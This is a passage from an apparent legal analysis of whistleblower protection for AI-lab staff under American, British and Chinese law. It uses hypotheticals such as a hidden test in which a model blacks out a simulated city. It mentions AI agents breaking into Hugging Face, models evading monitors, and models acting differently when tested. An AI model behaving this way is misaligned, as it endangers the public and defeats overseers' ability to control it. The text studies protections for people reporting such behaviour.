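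Even the tester in San Francisco has to choose the recipient carefully. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, and to people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. The EU's AI Office is not on that list. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of suspected breaches of federal, state or local rules, so a breach of the EU's AI Act would not be enough. The tester could therefore be fully protected when reporting a danger to the attorney general, yet neither Californian nor European law would clearly forbid the company from dismissing the tester for sending the same document to the AI Office. Reporting to the attorney general first would help, because the company would then have to show that the protected report was not the reason for the dismissal.

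### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still before Congress in August 2026, would protect more people than SB 53, including independent contractors and employees outside safety roles. Under the bill's original version, an employee could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay.

The bill as introduced contains no clause on work abroad. After *Liu* and *Daramola*, courts would almost certainly read it as applying only within the United States, however dangerous the model. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that covers anyone who works on a model for an American developer or its subsidiaries. A broader version could include foreign developers that sell in the United States, but that would raise the objection in *Liu* about regulating how foreign companies treat their own staff.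 The narrower version would cover staff in the London and Montreal offices of American laboratories, where the foreign government is less likely to object and employees often already report to American managers.

### Tips about smuggled chips

American agencies also want a different kind of information from inside foreign AI companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls on advanced chips and takes confidential tips about violations. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network can pay for tips about money laundering and breaches of sanctions. In 2023, the Commerce bureau's head of enforcement noted that some tips about export controls might also earn a Treasury award.

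In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give the bureau its own award programme. As introduced, the bill would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers and other violators, and protect them against retaliation. The programme would resemble the SEC's and would probably have the same weakness. A purchasing manager in Shenzhen could receive a reward, but the retaliation rule probably would not cover the manager unless Congress expressly extended it abroad. Chinese law might also punish the manager for sending the information.

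All these channels concern breaches of trade law. If the engineer in London learned that the data centre in Singapore was using chips that the United States had barred her employer from buying, American officials would have a reason to investigate and perhaps a way to pay her. They could pursue the sellers and try to cut off the supply. The case would not cover the grid test, and an official who read about it would have to pass it to someone else. An insider who knows about both has a financial reason to report the chips, though the test may be much more important.

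## A safety concern at a London laboratory under UK whistleblowing law

American retaliation law probably does not cover people who work in London for American AI companies, but British law usually does. Suppose the engineer who found the grid test works for a London laboratory with an American parent, such as Google DeepMind, instead of the company in Hangzhou. Her rights come from Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which the *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998* added. Part IVA covers England, Wales and Scotland, and Northern Ireland has its own similar rules.

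The law protects her only if her report is a "protected disclosure", no matter how dangerous the model is. To qualify, she must be a worker, and the report must concern a kind of wrongdoing listed in the statute. She must also reasonably believe that making the report is in the public interest, and she must make it to someone the law permits.

### Who counts as a worker

Workers include employees and anyone who agrees to do work personally for a business that isn't their client or customer. Part IVA adds agency staff and some trainees. In *Clyde & Co v Bates van Winkelhof* (2014), the Supreme Court held that a partner in a London law firm was a worker. The partner had reported that the head of an associated firm in Tanzania had admitted paying bribes. A tester whom an agency sends to the laboratory for three months would normally qualify, but a consultant who audits models for a dozen clients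 probably would not.

Most job applicants have no protection either. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, warns that after a recent court ruling the law protects people only in their current job, so a future employer can reject them for having spoken up. That could matter a great deal in a field with few large employers. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, by contrast, covers applicants and the self-employed.

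### Testing three concerns against section 43B

Section 43B lists the wrongdoing that a worker may report: crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, environmental damage, and deliberate concealment of any of these. The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely in the future. Under section 43B(2), it can happen in any country and be governed by any country's law. If the laboratory left the grid test out of documentation that the EU's AI Act requires, a British tribunal could treat that as a breach of a legal obligation.

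Her belief has to be reasonable, but it doesn't have to be correct. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that a worker who reasonably believes someone has committed a crime can be protected even if the conduct turns out not to be criminal. Her report also has to convey information. "The model is dangerous" would probably be too vague, but the date of the test, the set-up of the simulated city and what the model did to the city's power supply should be enough.

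The hidden grid test fits best under the category of danger to health or safety, which does not require a breach of law. A long blackout endangers many people, including those on ventilators at home. Her managers' order to keep quiet may also count as concealment of that danger.

The difficulty is the word "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a consultant had warned that a company's redundancy plan could break employment law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "could" was not enough and that a future breach had to be more probable than not. If a tribunal applied this to the grid test, she might have to show that the model would probably attack a real grid, and one simulation can hardly show that. But the test in section 43B is whether someone is likely to be *endangered*, and people can be in danger even when harm is not probable. A worker who reports a faulty brake does not have to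 think that the next journey will end in a crash. On that reading, she would only need to believe that the company was likely to release or use the model without adequate safeguards. No court is known to have settled the point for an AI model.

Now suppose she knows only that the laboratory has broken a voluntary promise about safety. Parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of this in August 2025. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), Google pledged to be open about how it carried out safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models.

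Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without details of its safety testing. On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians from several parties, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, accused the company of violating its pledges. PauseAI published their letter to Google DeepMind's chief executive, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which three more people have since signed. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, describes PauseAI as a group of political activists.

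PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of one commitment by publishing its first safety report almost a month after the public could use the model. It also argued that Google had explicitly violated another by not saying whether governments had tested the model, because reporters had asked directly. In late April Google had added to its report that there were outside testers, but didn't name them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked its models, according to TIME. The exceptions in the pledge make PauseAI's first claim hard to prove. The second is stronger, because Google could have named a government tester without revealing any test results.

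An insider who reported this to an outside body would have a weak claim to protection, because a voluntary pledge creates no legal obligation and a late report does not in itself endanger anyone. Her claim would be stronger if the broken promise revealed one of the matters listed in section 43B. If the laboratory told customers that it had tested a model in a way it hadn't, it may have broken consumer law. If the missing report would have shown a dangerous capability, she can report the danger. But if the tests were reassuring and the company was merely slow to publish them, she probably has no protection for complaining. The 60 parliamentarians did not need this protection, but they had to rely on press reports.

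In the third case, the engineer has worked on the laboratory's next few models and believes that within two years one of them will probably escape its developers' control and kill many people. She has no hidden test or broken promise to report, and nobody has yet broken any law. Section 43B still allows for such a concern, because the health and safety category covers future dangers and "any individual" need not be someone she can name. This gives British workers more protection than most American workers have.

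An engineer who reports a safety concern would have to persuade a tribunal that her belief was reasonable, even though experts disagree widely about such concerns. Tribunals judge professionals by what someone with their knowledge could reasonably believe, so an engineer who can explain her evidence has a stronger case than one who repeats a forecast she read online. Results showing that each successive model was better at evading its monitors might be enough. An engineer whose model behaves differently when it seems to detect a test would have to explain why this suggests danger rather than a harmless quirk.

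### The public-interest test

Since 2013, section 43B has also required a worker to reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this requirement mainly to stop people from using whistleblowing law for disputes about their own contracts.

The public interest test may be easy to meet, as the leading case, *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), shows. Nurmohamed, a director at the estate agents Chestertons, complained that the company had misstated its accounts to reduce the commission it paid to about 100 senior managers, including him. The company argued that this was a private quarrel, but the Court of Appeal held that the disclosure met the test. It told tribunals to consider how many people the disclosure affects, how important their interests are, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and who the alleged wrongdoer is. A disclosure can meet the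 test even if the worker has selfish motives.

All three of the engineer's concerns should pass the public interest test. A danger to a city's power supply affects far more people than the commission of 100 managers, and a large AI developer is a more prominent wrongdoer than a firm of estate agents. Her case would not be weaker if she also disliked her manager or hoped to stop a rival team's project.

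### Whom she can tell

The conditions are stricter for reports made outside the company. She can tell her employer under section 43C, or a lawyer while seeking legal advice under section 43D, without having to prove much. Section 43E lets some workers report to a government minister, but only if ministers appoint their employer or its members, so it would not cover someone at a private laboratory who wrote to the minister for AI.

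Section 43F covers disclosures to prescribed persons, which are regulators and other bodies that the government has listed for particular subjects. The government guidance *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons* explains that they can receive disclosures on matters within their remit. The insider must reasonably believe that her report falls within the body's remit and that its contents are substantially true.

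Disclosures to anyone else, including a journalist or a foreign regulator, come under section 43G or 43H. She must again believe that the information is substantially true, and she must not be acting for personal gain. Section 43G also requires one of three reasons for the disclosure. She must reasonably fear retaliation, have already reported much the same information to her employer or a prescribed person, or, if no prescribed person covers the subject, reasonably believe that her employer would destroy or hide the evidence. Her choice of recipient under section 43G must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Section 43H requires none of these three reasons, but the failure must be "exceptionally serious", which the guidance says a tribunal or court would have to judge case by case. A model that could black out a city might well qualify, but she would find out only after making the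 disclosure.

The European Commission's AI Office is not a prescribed person. If the insider wants to use its anonymous tool, the safest course under British law is to tell her employer first, wait for an answer, and then report to the AI Office. A tribunal would probably consider a regulator with power over the model a more reasonable choice than a newspaper. But telling her employer first also warns it, and she loses much of the benefit of anonymity.

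An employer could also argue that a worker who reported to the SEC in hope of an award acted for personal gain and so lost her protection. British tribunals ignore rewards payable under an "enactment" when they decide whether someone acted for gain, but that word probably means British legislation.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, tests advanced models, often before release. Its staff would understand the grid test better than anyone else in government. But the institute does not appear to be on the list of prescribed persons, so a report to it has to meet the same conditions as one to a journalist.

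It also could not do much on its own authority. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, though they credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. In April 2026 the minister for AI described its role as building an evidence base to inform the government's decisions, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its staff could use the engineer's report to run a similar test on a model they already had, but they could not legally compel the company to give them the relevant version.

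A laboratory could partly solve the protection problem on its own. Under section 43C(2), a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure the employer has authorised counts as having told the employer. If Google DeepMind named the institute in its whistleblowing policy, the company's staff could report to the institute under the least demanding conditions in the Act. The government could protect reports to the institute from staff at every laboratory by adding it to the list, which requires a ministerial order, not a new Act. Neither step would give the institute any power to act on what it learned.

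### What the listed bodies could do

Several regulators on the list deal with some aspect of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the resulting legal framework as patchy, with no single body coordinating it.

The Information Commissioner enforces data protection law and can demand documents, inspect premises and impose large fines. The commissioner could act if the laboratory had trained the model on medical records without permission, or if the hidden test showed that the model revealed people's private details. The grid test involves a simulated city and probably no personal data, so it is probably outside the commissioner's remit. The broken promise and the future catastrophe would also be outside it unless they involved personal data.

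Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which covers illegal content and material harmful to children. It might be interested in a hidden test showing that a chatbot readily produces such material. In May 2026 a minister told MPs that the government had taken powers to extend the rules on illegal content to chatbots they had not covered, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But an attack on a power station does not fit well in the category of illegal content, and Ofcom has no general duty to prevent AI disasters.

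The Competition and Markets Authority is the best choice for the broken promise. It enforces consumer law and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An engineer could give it a sales brochure that advertises outside safety tests, along with emails proving that nobody carried them out. The authority would have to show that the claim was likely to affect customers' decisions, which is easier for a brochure than for a pledge at a summit in Seoul. It could act on the grid test or the catastrophe only if the company had misled customers about the danger.

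The Health and Safety Executive inspects workplaces, and its remit includes dangers to the public from people's work. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, employers must protect outsiders from such dangers as far as is reasonably practicable. An inspector can enter premises, question staff and stop an activity that involves a risk of serious injury, even if the employer has broken no rule. Read literally, the Act could cover a laboratory that gives a dangerous model access to the internet.

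Stopping the work would be a bold use of the law, since the executive is not known to have stopped work on an AI model because of what the model might do. Its inspectors know about scaffolding and chemical plants, so they would need an outside expert, perhaps from the AI Security Institute, to tell them whether the grid test meant anything. A tribunal hearing the company's appeal might also find the connection between a simulation and an injury to a member of the public too remote. But the engineer can be protected even if the executive does not act. She needs only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within its remit, and she has a respectable argument for the grid test. The future catastrophe would be harder to argue, unless she could connect it to work going on at the laboratory now.

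Members of the House of Commons are also on the list, for any subject that another listed body covers. MPs can question ministers and bring a concern to a select committee, but they cannot inspect a laboratory. On 13 October 2026, former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told one such committee that they had left over safety concerns. The committee then questioned representatives of four AI companies about this evidence, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Parliamentary privilege also protects witnesses from being sued in a British court for what they tell a committee. This may be the most useful route in Britain for a danger that no regulator clearly covers, though it is public.

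None of these bodies has to investigate a report merely because a whistleblower sent it. Protect's *Responding to the publication of the government’s Employment Rights Bill* objects that the law doesn't require anyone who receives a concern, including the employer, to investigate it.

### If the company retaliates

Section 47B gives a worker the right not to suffer any detriment because of a protected disclosure. A detriment can be a blocked promotion, a bad reference or removal from a project. The engineer can also bring a claim against the colleague responsible. If she is an employee and the company dismisses her mainly because of the report, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however briefly she has worked there.

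There is no upper limit on compensation for a researcher dismissed for whistleblowing, which matters because AI researchers are highly paid. If she applies within seven days of her dismissal and is likely to win, the tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing. It can also order the company to take her back, but if the company refuses, the tribunal can only award her more money.

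Employers often argue that they acted for a reason other than the disclosure. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the school could discipline him for the break-in, because the law protects the disclosure but not the investigation that led to it. The engineer would be in a similar position if she had opened the test logs without permission. In *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022), the same court upheld a finding that a bank had dismissed an auditor for the way she criticised a colleague, not for the concern she had raised. The engineer therefore takes less risk if she reports that a test result is missing without calling her manager a liar.

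A tribunal decides only how the employer treated her. It cannot investigate what she reported, as WhistleblowersUK, a campaign group, told MPs in *Public Office (Accountability) Bill — amendments* (2025). She could win a large sum in compensation while the model stayed in use.

### Staff who work outside Britain

A disclosure can qualify under section 43B(2) wherever the wrongdoing happened, but the whistleblower's protection depends heavily on where they work. The Act does not specify where its employment rights apply, so judges have decided this, mostly in ordinary unfair dismissal cases.

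In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the right normally belongs to people who work in Great Britain. It said the right could also cover people who travel constantly from a British base and a few who live abroad, such as a foreign correspondent posted overseas by a British newspaper. Lawson, a security guard at a British military base on Ascension Island, could bring his claim because he worked in what was in effect a British enclave. In a related case, a pilot based at Heathrow could bring his claim although his employer was a Hong Kong company. If the engineer works in London, it should therefore make no difference that the company is from Hangzhou.

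The Supreme Court loosened these categories in *Ravat v Halliburton* (2012). Ravat lived in Preston, England, and commuted to Libya, alternating 28 days there with 28 at home. The court asked whether his connection with Britain and its employment law was strong enough for Parliament to have wanted a British tribunal to hear the case, and found that it was. He had a British home and a British employer, which had assured him that British law would protect him. The court added that people who both live and work abroad need an especially strong connection.

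UK whistleblowing law would probably still protect a researcher sent to California for six months by a London laboratory. It probably would not protect a researcher who moved there permanently on an American contract, even one who was a British citizen with a manager in London. The outcome would be hard to predict for someone working remotely from Lisbon for the London office. The British approach resembles the American one in *Daramola*, though British judges have been more willing to apply their law to people who work abroad.

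An American parent company could not defeat the engineer's claim by specifying Californian law in the contract, because the Act makes the law governing a person's employment irrelevant to these rights.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

American companies can also restrain a former employee in Britain by enforcing a contract through private arbitration in the United States. The best-known case concerns social media, but AI companies also ask departing staff to sign such agreements.

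Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, worked for Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 to 2017 and became its director of global public policy. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused a senior executive of sexual harassment. She also claimed that the company had explored ways to appease Chinese censors so it could enter the Chinese market, RNZ (2025) reported.

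Meta took Wynn-Williams to the American Arbitration Association, relying on her severance agreement. After a hearing that she did not attend, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without emergency relief. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025), he told her to stop promoting her book and, as far as she could, to stop its further publication. He gave no orders to the publisher, Macmillan, which had argued that the agreement did not bind it. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the book "false and defamatory" and wrote that the ruling confirmed it should never have been published.

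A month later she testified to a US Senate subcommittee. She has also made disclosures to federal regulators, according to *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), which opened her lawsuit against Meta. She filed it in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026, more than 15 months after the first order, and argued that Meta was punishing her for those disclosures as well as for the book. *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (Selendy Gay, 2026), a statement from her lawyers, says she asked the court to halt the arbitration and cancel the interim award that restricts her speech. She also wants the court to declare the severance agreement unenforceable, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Blueprint prize winner fights her gag order in court*.

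The order against Wynn-Williams has had effects in Britain. At the Hay Festival in Wales, she sat silently on a panel while the other speakers talked, and the organisers took her book off sale, according to Particle News' *Meta Arbitration Order Silences Ex‑Facebook Whistleblower Onstage*. In September 2025 the Labour MP Louise Haigh told the Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The arbitrator who made the first order came from the American body, although some coverage, including Slashdot's *Meta's UK Arbitration 'Threatens to Bankrupt' Facebook Whistleblower, Says Her Lawyer*, called the proceedings British. Meta says that when she left, she voluntarily agreed not to disparage the company.

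Section 43J of the British Act would treat such an agreement differently. It voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that the term would stop the worker from making a protected disclosure. It covers both severance agreements and employment contracts, and both former and current workers. If a London laboratory's severance terms forbade the engineer to criticise it, the company could not enforce that ban against her report to the Health and Safety Executive about the grid test.

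But section 43J might not have helped much with Wynn-Williams's book. Sections 43G and 43H both require that the person making the disclosure not act for personal gain, and someone who sells a memoir will struggle to show that. Her disclosures to regulators and the Senate would have had a better chance of protection. Under *Ravat*, she would also have needed a strong enough connection between her old job and Britain, and ties she formed after leaving Meta would probably count for little.

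Section 43J might not cover the share agreement of a London engineer at an American company. The section refers to agreements with the worker's employer, which is usually the British subsidiary. For some staff the shares are worth more than the salary, but they probably come from the American parent, under a separate agreement with its own confidentiality terms. A court might read the section generously enough to include the parent, but its wording does not clearly do so.

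British courts have considered whether arbitration can be a form of retaliation. *Judicial Proceedings Immunity Can't Stop Whistleblower Claim* (Beaver, 2025) reports that in December 2025 an appeals court in London revived a former charity worker's claim that his employer had started arbitration against him because he blew the whistle on the alleged abuse of staff. He still had to prove the claim. If he succeeds, a company that takes its London engineer to arbitration over a protected report could have to compensate her.

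### Attempts to change the law

The *Employment Rights Act 2025* amended section 43B to add sexual harassment to the list of wrongdoing that a worker may report. This makes little difference to someone with a concern about an AI model.

Campaigners had wanted much more from the same Act. In July 2025 a group of amendments would have required the government to set up an Office of the Whistleblower within a year. Parallel Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill Debate* (2025) gives the text, under which the office's main duty was to protect whistleblowers and oversee how others dealt with them. It would have offered advice and financial redress, and taken cases from people who had lost their jobs. Pump Court Chambers' *Proposed changes to the whistleblowing regime* (2025) explains that intentionally or recklessly harming a whistleblower would have been a crime. The office would have given the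 engineer a single place to go when she couldn't tell which regulator covered the grid test. Parliament left the office out of the Act. In September 2025 the government also rejected a separate House of Lords amendment to strengthen the rules on protected disclosures, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

By then, the government had published its own research, which the previous government had begun in 2023. *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* assessed the law against its original aims, which were to give workers a route for disclosures, protect them, and encourage a culture in which employers and prescribed persons act on those disclosures. The law supports the first two aims with legal rights, but relies mostly on the goodwill of employers and prescribed persons for the third.

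AI-specific proposals focus on dangers that break no law. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that legislators expressly protect disclosures about catastrophic risks, however the danger might arise. In Britain this would mostly remove doubt, since section 43B already covers future dangers to health and safety. It would help most with the third concern, because the engineer would not have to argue about whether the danger counts as "likely".

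*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules on AI safety. The tenth is insufficient protection for whistleblowers. The others include the lack of a legal power to access models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a model's release. These matter to an insider at least as much as whistleblower protection, which does not by itself ensure that anyone acts on a report. The committee also notes that most of the leading models are developed by companies in the United States and China, beyond Britain's legal reach.

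Another committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, had already called for an AI bill and a single regulator to enforce it on 14 September 2026. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country yet had an approach fit for purpose. Such a regulator would be a natural addition to the list of prescribed persons. It would also give the engineer one body that could both receive her report and act on it, provided its remit covered dangerous capabilities as well as the committee's main concerns, discrimination and privacy.

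The government had two months to respond but missed the deadline of 14 November. Until then, ministers had maintained that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had asked the minister for AI whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 November the Prime Minister published a letter on AI to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees. Business Quarter reported in December that Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a British AI bill. Britain hopes to negotiate those principles during its G20 presidency in 2027. Until Parliament passes an AI bill, the engineer has to fit her concern into one of the categories of wrongdoing that legislators listed in 1998.

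## An employee of a Chinese AI laboratory

Suppose a colleague in Hangzhou set up the simulated city for the grid test and watched the model black it out. He knows more about the test than the engineer in London does, but the British law that protects her almost certainly doesn't cover him, because he lives in China and works there under a Chinese contract.

Several authorities in China invite company insiders to come forward, and some pay them. The common claim that staff of Chinese laboratories have no safe channel for a warning is therefore too sweeping for reports made inside China. So is the statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, especially in AI safety. Reporting to a foreign authority is much more dangerous, because the employee could commit a crime by doing it.

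### Complaining about a public AI service

China's main rules on chatbots and similar products are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities when a service breaks the law or the measures. A user is anyone who uses the service to generate content, so the colleague could presumably qualify by opening an account on his employer's chatbot, though the drafters evidently had customers in mind. Article 15 also requires companies to run a complaints channel for the public, but this is of little use to someone who wants to report the managers in charge of it. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* notes that these duties still apply alongside newer AI rules.

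The measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. If the Hangzhou company sold the model only in Europe, or kept it for its own staff, the colleague would have nothing to report under these rules. The EU's AI Act may also not cover some internal models, so a model could fall outside both sets of rules.

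The measures apply poorly to the grid test, even if the model is a public chatbot. Article 4 prohibits content that endangers national security and forbids endangering other people's physical or mental well-being. A chatbot that explained to a user how to black out a city would probably breach it, but a simulation that only the company's staff saw probably would not. The measures also contain no express duty to test for dangerous capabilities or to publish the results.

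Officials who inspect a service must keep commercial secrets and personal information confidential, but the measures don't forbid an employer to punish the person who complained. Two broader statutes, the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, let anyone report a breach and require the authorities to protect the person's lawful rights and keep their details confidential. Neither specifies a remedy for an employee whose company finds out about the report and dismisses him.

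The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, also runs a centre that takes reports of illegal and harmful online content. The centre deals mostly with material such as pornography, fraud and rumours. It would be a suitable place to report a screenshot of the chatbot giving advice on sabotage, but not a private test log.

Since November 2025, companies that operate networks have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours. The rules encourage individuals to report them too. But an incident counts only if it harmed a network, a computer system or its data, and the grid test harmed nothing real. If the model had escaped and broken into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the colleague would have a much stronger case for reporting it this way.

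### Rewards for insiders

The market regulator offers insiders more than the internet regulator does. In December 2019 it promised to encourage company insiders to report violations and to protect them better, according to Xinhua's *China encourages whistleblowing to improve market regulation* (2019). Two years later, national reward rules took effect, which the town government of Shijie (誓节镇, 2022) has posted in full. An informant receives 1%, 3% or 5% of the fine and confiscated income, depending on how serious the case is and how good the evidence is, up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000). Insiders can get a higher rate if the local finance department agrees. They can qualify even if they took part in the wrongdoing, which would matter to the colleague if he had helped leave the grid test out of the company's files.

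Informants may stay anonymous and still collect the reward by agreeing on a password with an official. Officials who leak an informant's name or tip off the company face discipline or prosecution. But the rules don't mention retaliation by an employer.

They cover food, medicines, industrial products and equipment such as lifts and boilers, as well as serious violations that create a systemic risk or endanger people's lives and property. A dangerous model might fall under these serious violations. But the regulator pays only when a case within its remit ends in a heavy penalty or a criminal conviction, so the colleague would have to find a rule that the company had broken.

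Beijing brought in its own version on 1 October 2026. According to the Beijing News (新京报) in *北京两部门出新规* (2026), insiders get rewards 10% larger than other informants do, and they may report "major hidden risks" as well as violations. The city counts former staff as insiders for a year after they leave. It asks insiders to give their real names, though, and the industries it lists for them don't include AI. An earlier draft, described in the newspaper's *北京举报奖励新规征求意见* (2026), would also have required insiders to prove they worked for the company and let officials give them a code to use instead of their name.

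The idea of rewarding reports of hidden risks predates the Beijing rules. In September 2019 the State Council (国务院, 2019), China's cabinet, told regulators to set up systems for whistleblowers and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection. It wanted these to cover people who report major hidden risks, so a report about the grid test would fit well even if the company had broken no rule. In the same document, it told officials to give new technologies room to develop, but to supervise them strictly if they could have serious consequences. But these are instructions to officials, and the colleague couldn't rely on them in court. He needs a regulator to have set up a reporting channel for his industry.

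Chinese food safety officials had a national reporting system for people inside food companies running by July 2025, as Zhao (赵) describes in *食品安全内部知情人举报系统上线,谁能举报*. A deputy head of the market regulator explained that workers notice problems with ingredients and equipment first and can help stop a danger early. Much the same is true of people who test AI models.

China's securities regulator published its first list of rewarded whistleblowers in September 2026, with a top award of 1 million yuan, as Wu (吴, 2026) reported in *证监会公示首批“吹哨人”奖励名单！最高奖励100万元*. The list covered 17 cases, according to a commentary by Du (杜, 2026), *大力奖励资本市场“吹哨人”，让隐蔽的“作恶”无处遁形*. In one case, an accounting firm had forged, altered and destroyed its audit papers, and the regulator fined it 23.4 million yuan and suspended its securities work for six months. Leaving a dangerous result out of a model's safety file is similar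 concealment, and the internet regulator could largely copy this scheme for AI companies, though it is not known to have done so.

The clearest Chinese ban on retaliation is in the Work Safety Law, which forbids an employer to cut a worker's pay or end the contract because the worker criticised or reported safety problems at the company. Legislators wrote it with mines and factories in mind, and a labour tribunal might well decide that a simulated blackout is not a work-safety problem. No known case has tested this for an AI model. The Criminal Law also punishes retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, but only when the retaliation comes from state officials who abuse their power.

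### Whether Chinese regulators could act faster

The colleague would have little protection, but the officials who received his report would have broad powers to act on it. Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes the large chatbots. The regulator expects companies to complete its review before launch, so it already has a file on the service and a contact at the company. It can require the company to explain its training data and algorithms, provide technical help and suspend the service. Its inspectors can also visit the headquarters in Hangzhou, which officials from Brussels cannot do without China's consent.

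The internet regulator has moved quickly against very large companies. In July 2021, two days after Didi's shares began trading in New York, the regulator stopped the ride-hailing company from registering new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. By contrast, Apple and Google still offered DeepSeek's app in Germany months after Berlin's data protection commissioner had reported it to them. If the colleague only wants to stop a public chatbot from using the dangerous model, a Chinese regulator that believes him is probably his fastest option.

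The Chinese regulator might not recognize the danger an employee reports, because its reviews concentrate on what chatbots tell users. Technical requirements that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024 list 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of people's rights. Companies must keep at least 2,000 questions for testing their models' answers. An official used to checking such answers may not know how to interpret a log of an AI agent's actions in a simulated power station.

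Chinese policy does mention larger dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the country's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 encourages companies and officials to share information about AI risks and vulnerabilities but isn't binding. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks. An official could cite either document to justify looking into the grid test, but neither requires anyone to do so.

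Officials may also hesitate to stop a company that their government counts on in its competition with the United States. American and European officials face similar pressure, but journalists, courts and opposition politicians in those places can more easily find out when an agency ignores a report. A Chinese regulator could fix the problem within a week without anyone outside hearing of it, or it could do nothing, and the colleague might never learn which had happened.

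The argument from speed is much weaker for a model that the company uses only internally. The 2023 measures don't require anyone to review such a model, so the regulator would have no file to start from.

### What Chinese companies promise their staff

The colleague could first report to his own company. The Future of Life Institute compared the whistleblowing policies of nine AI developers, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously, how soon they get an answer, and whether the policy protects people who report a broken safety commitment. Most of the criteria come from international guidelines and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Seven outside experts then used the results, along with other evidence, to grade each company's governance.

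Anthropic's policy scored 5.7, Google's 5.6, OpenAI's 5.4 and Meta's 4.7. Alibaba's cloud division scored 0.5, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, a developer based in Beijing, scored 0.

The institute gave no points where it found no information. Alibaba and DeepSeek didn't answer its questionnaire, and Z.ai skipped the part about whistleblowing, so any of them may have internal procedures that outsiders can't see. The scores are also a poor guide to how well the law protects a company's staff. xAI scored only 1.0, although California's SB 53 protects safety staff who work there. The French developer Mistral scored the same as Alibaba, although EU rules protect its employees.

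Alibaba got its half point for a code of ethics that tells staff to report violations to a compliance officer and promises not to retaliate. The institute also recounts the case of an Alibaba employee who complained internally that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. The company ignored her complaints, and in August 2021 she made the accusation public. Alibaba fired the manager. In November it fired her too, saying she had spread false information and damaged its reputation, and it dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the case. The institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek or Z.ai. Staff there may have had nothing to complain about, or may have thought it wiser to keep quiet.

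### Li Wenliang and the Pangu account

Going public inside China is risky too, even for someone who turns out to be right. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned a group of former classmates about patients with what looked like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a reprimand for making untrue statements that had disturbed public order. Li caught the new coronavirus and died on 7 February 2020. In March the National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, found that the police had been wrong to reprimand him. The police withdrew the reprimand and apologised to his family.

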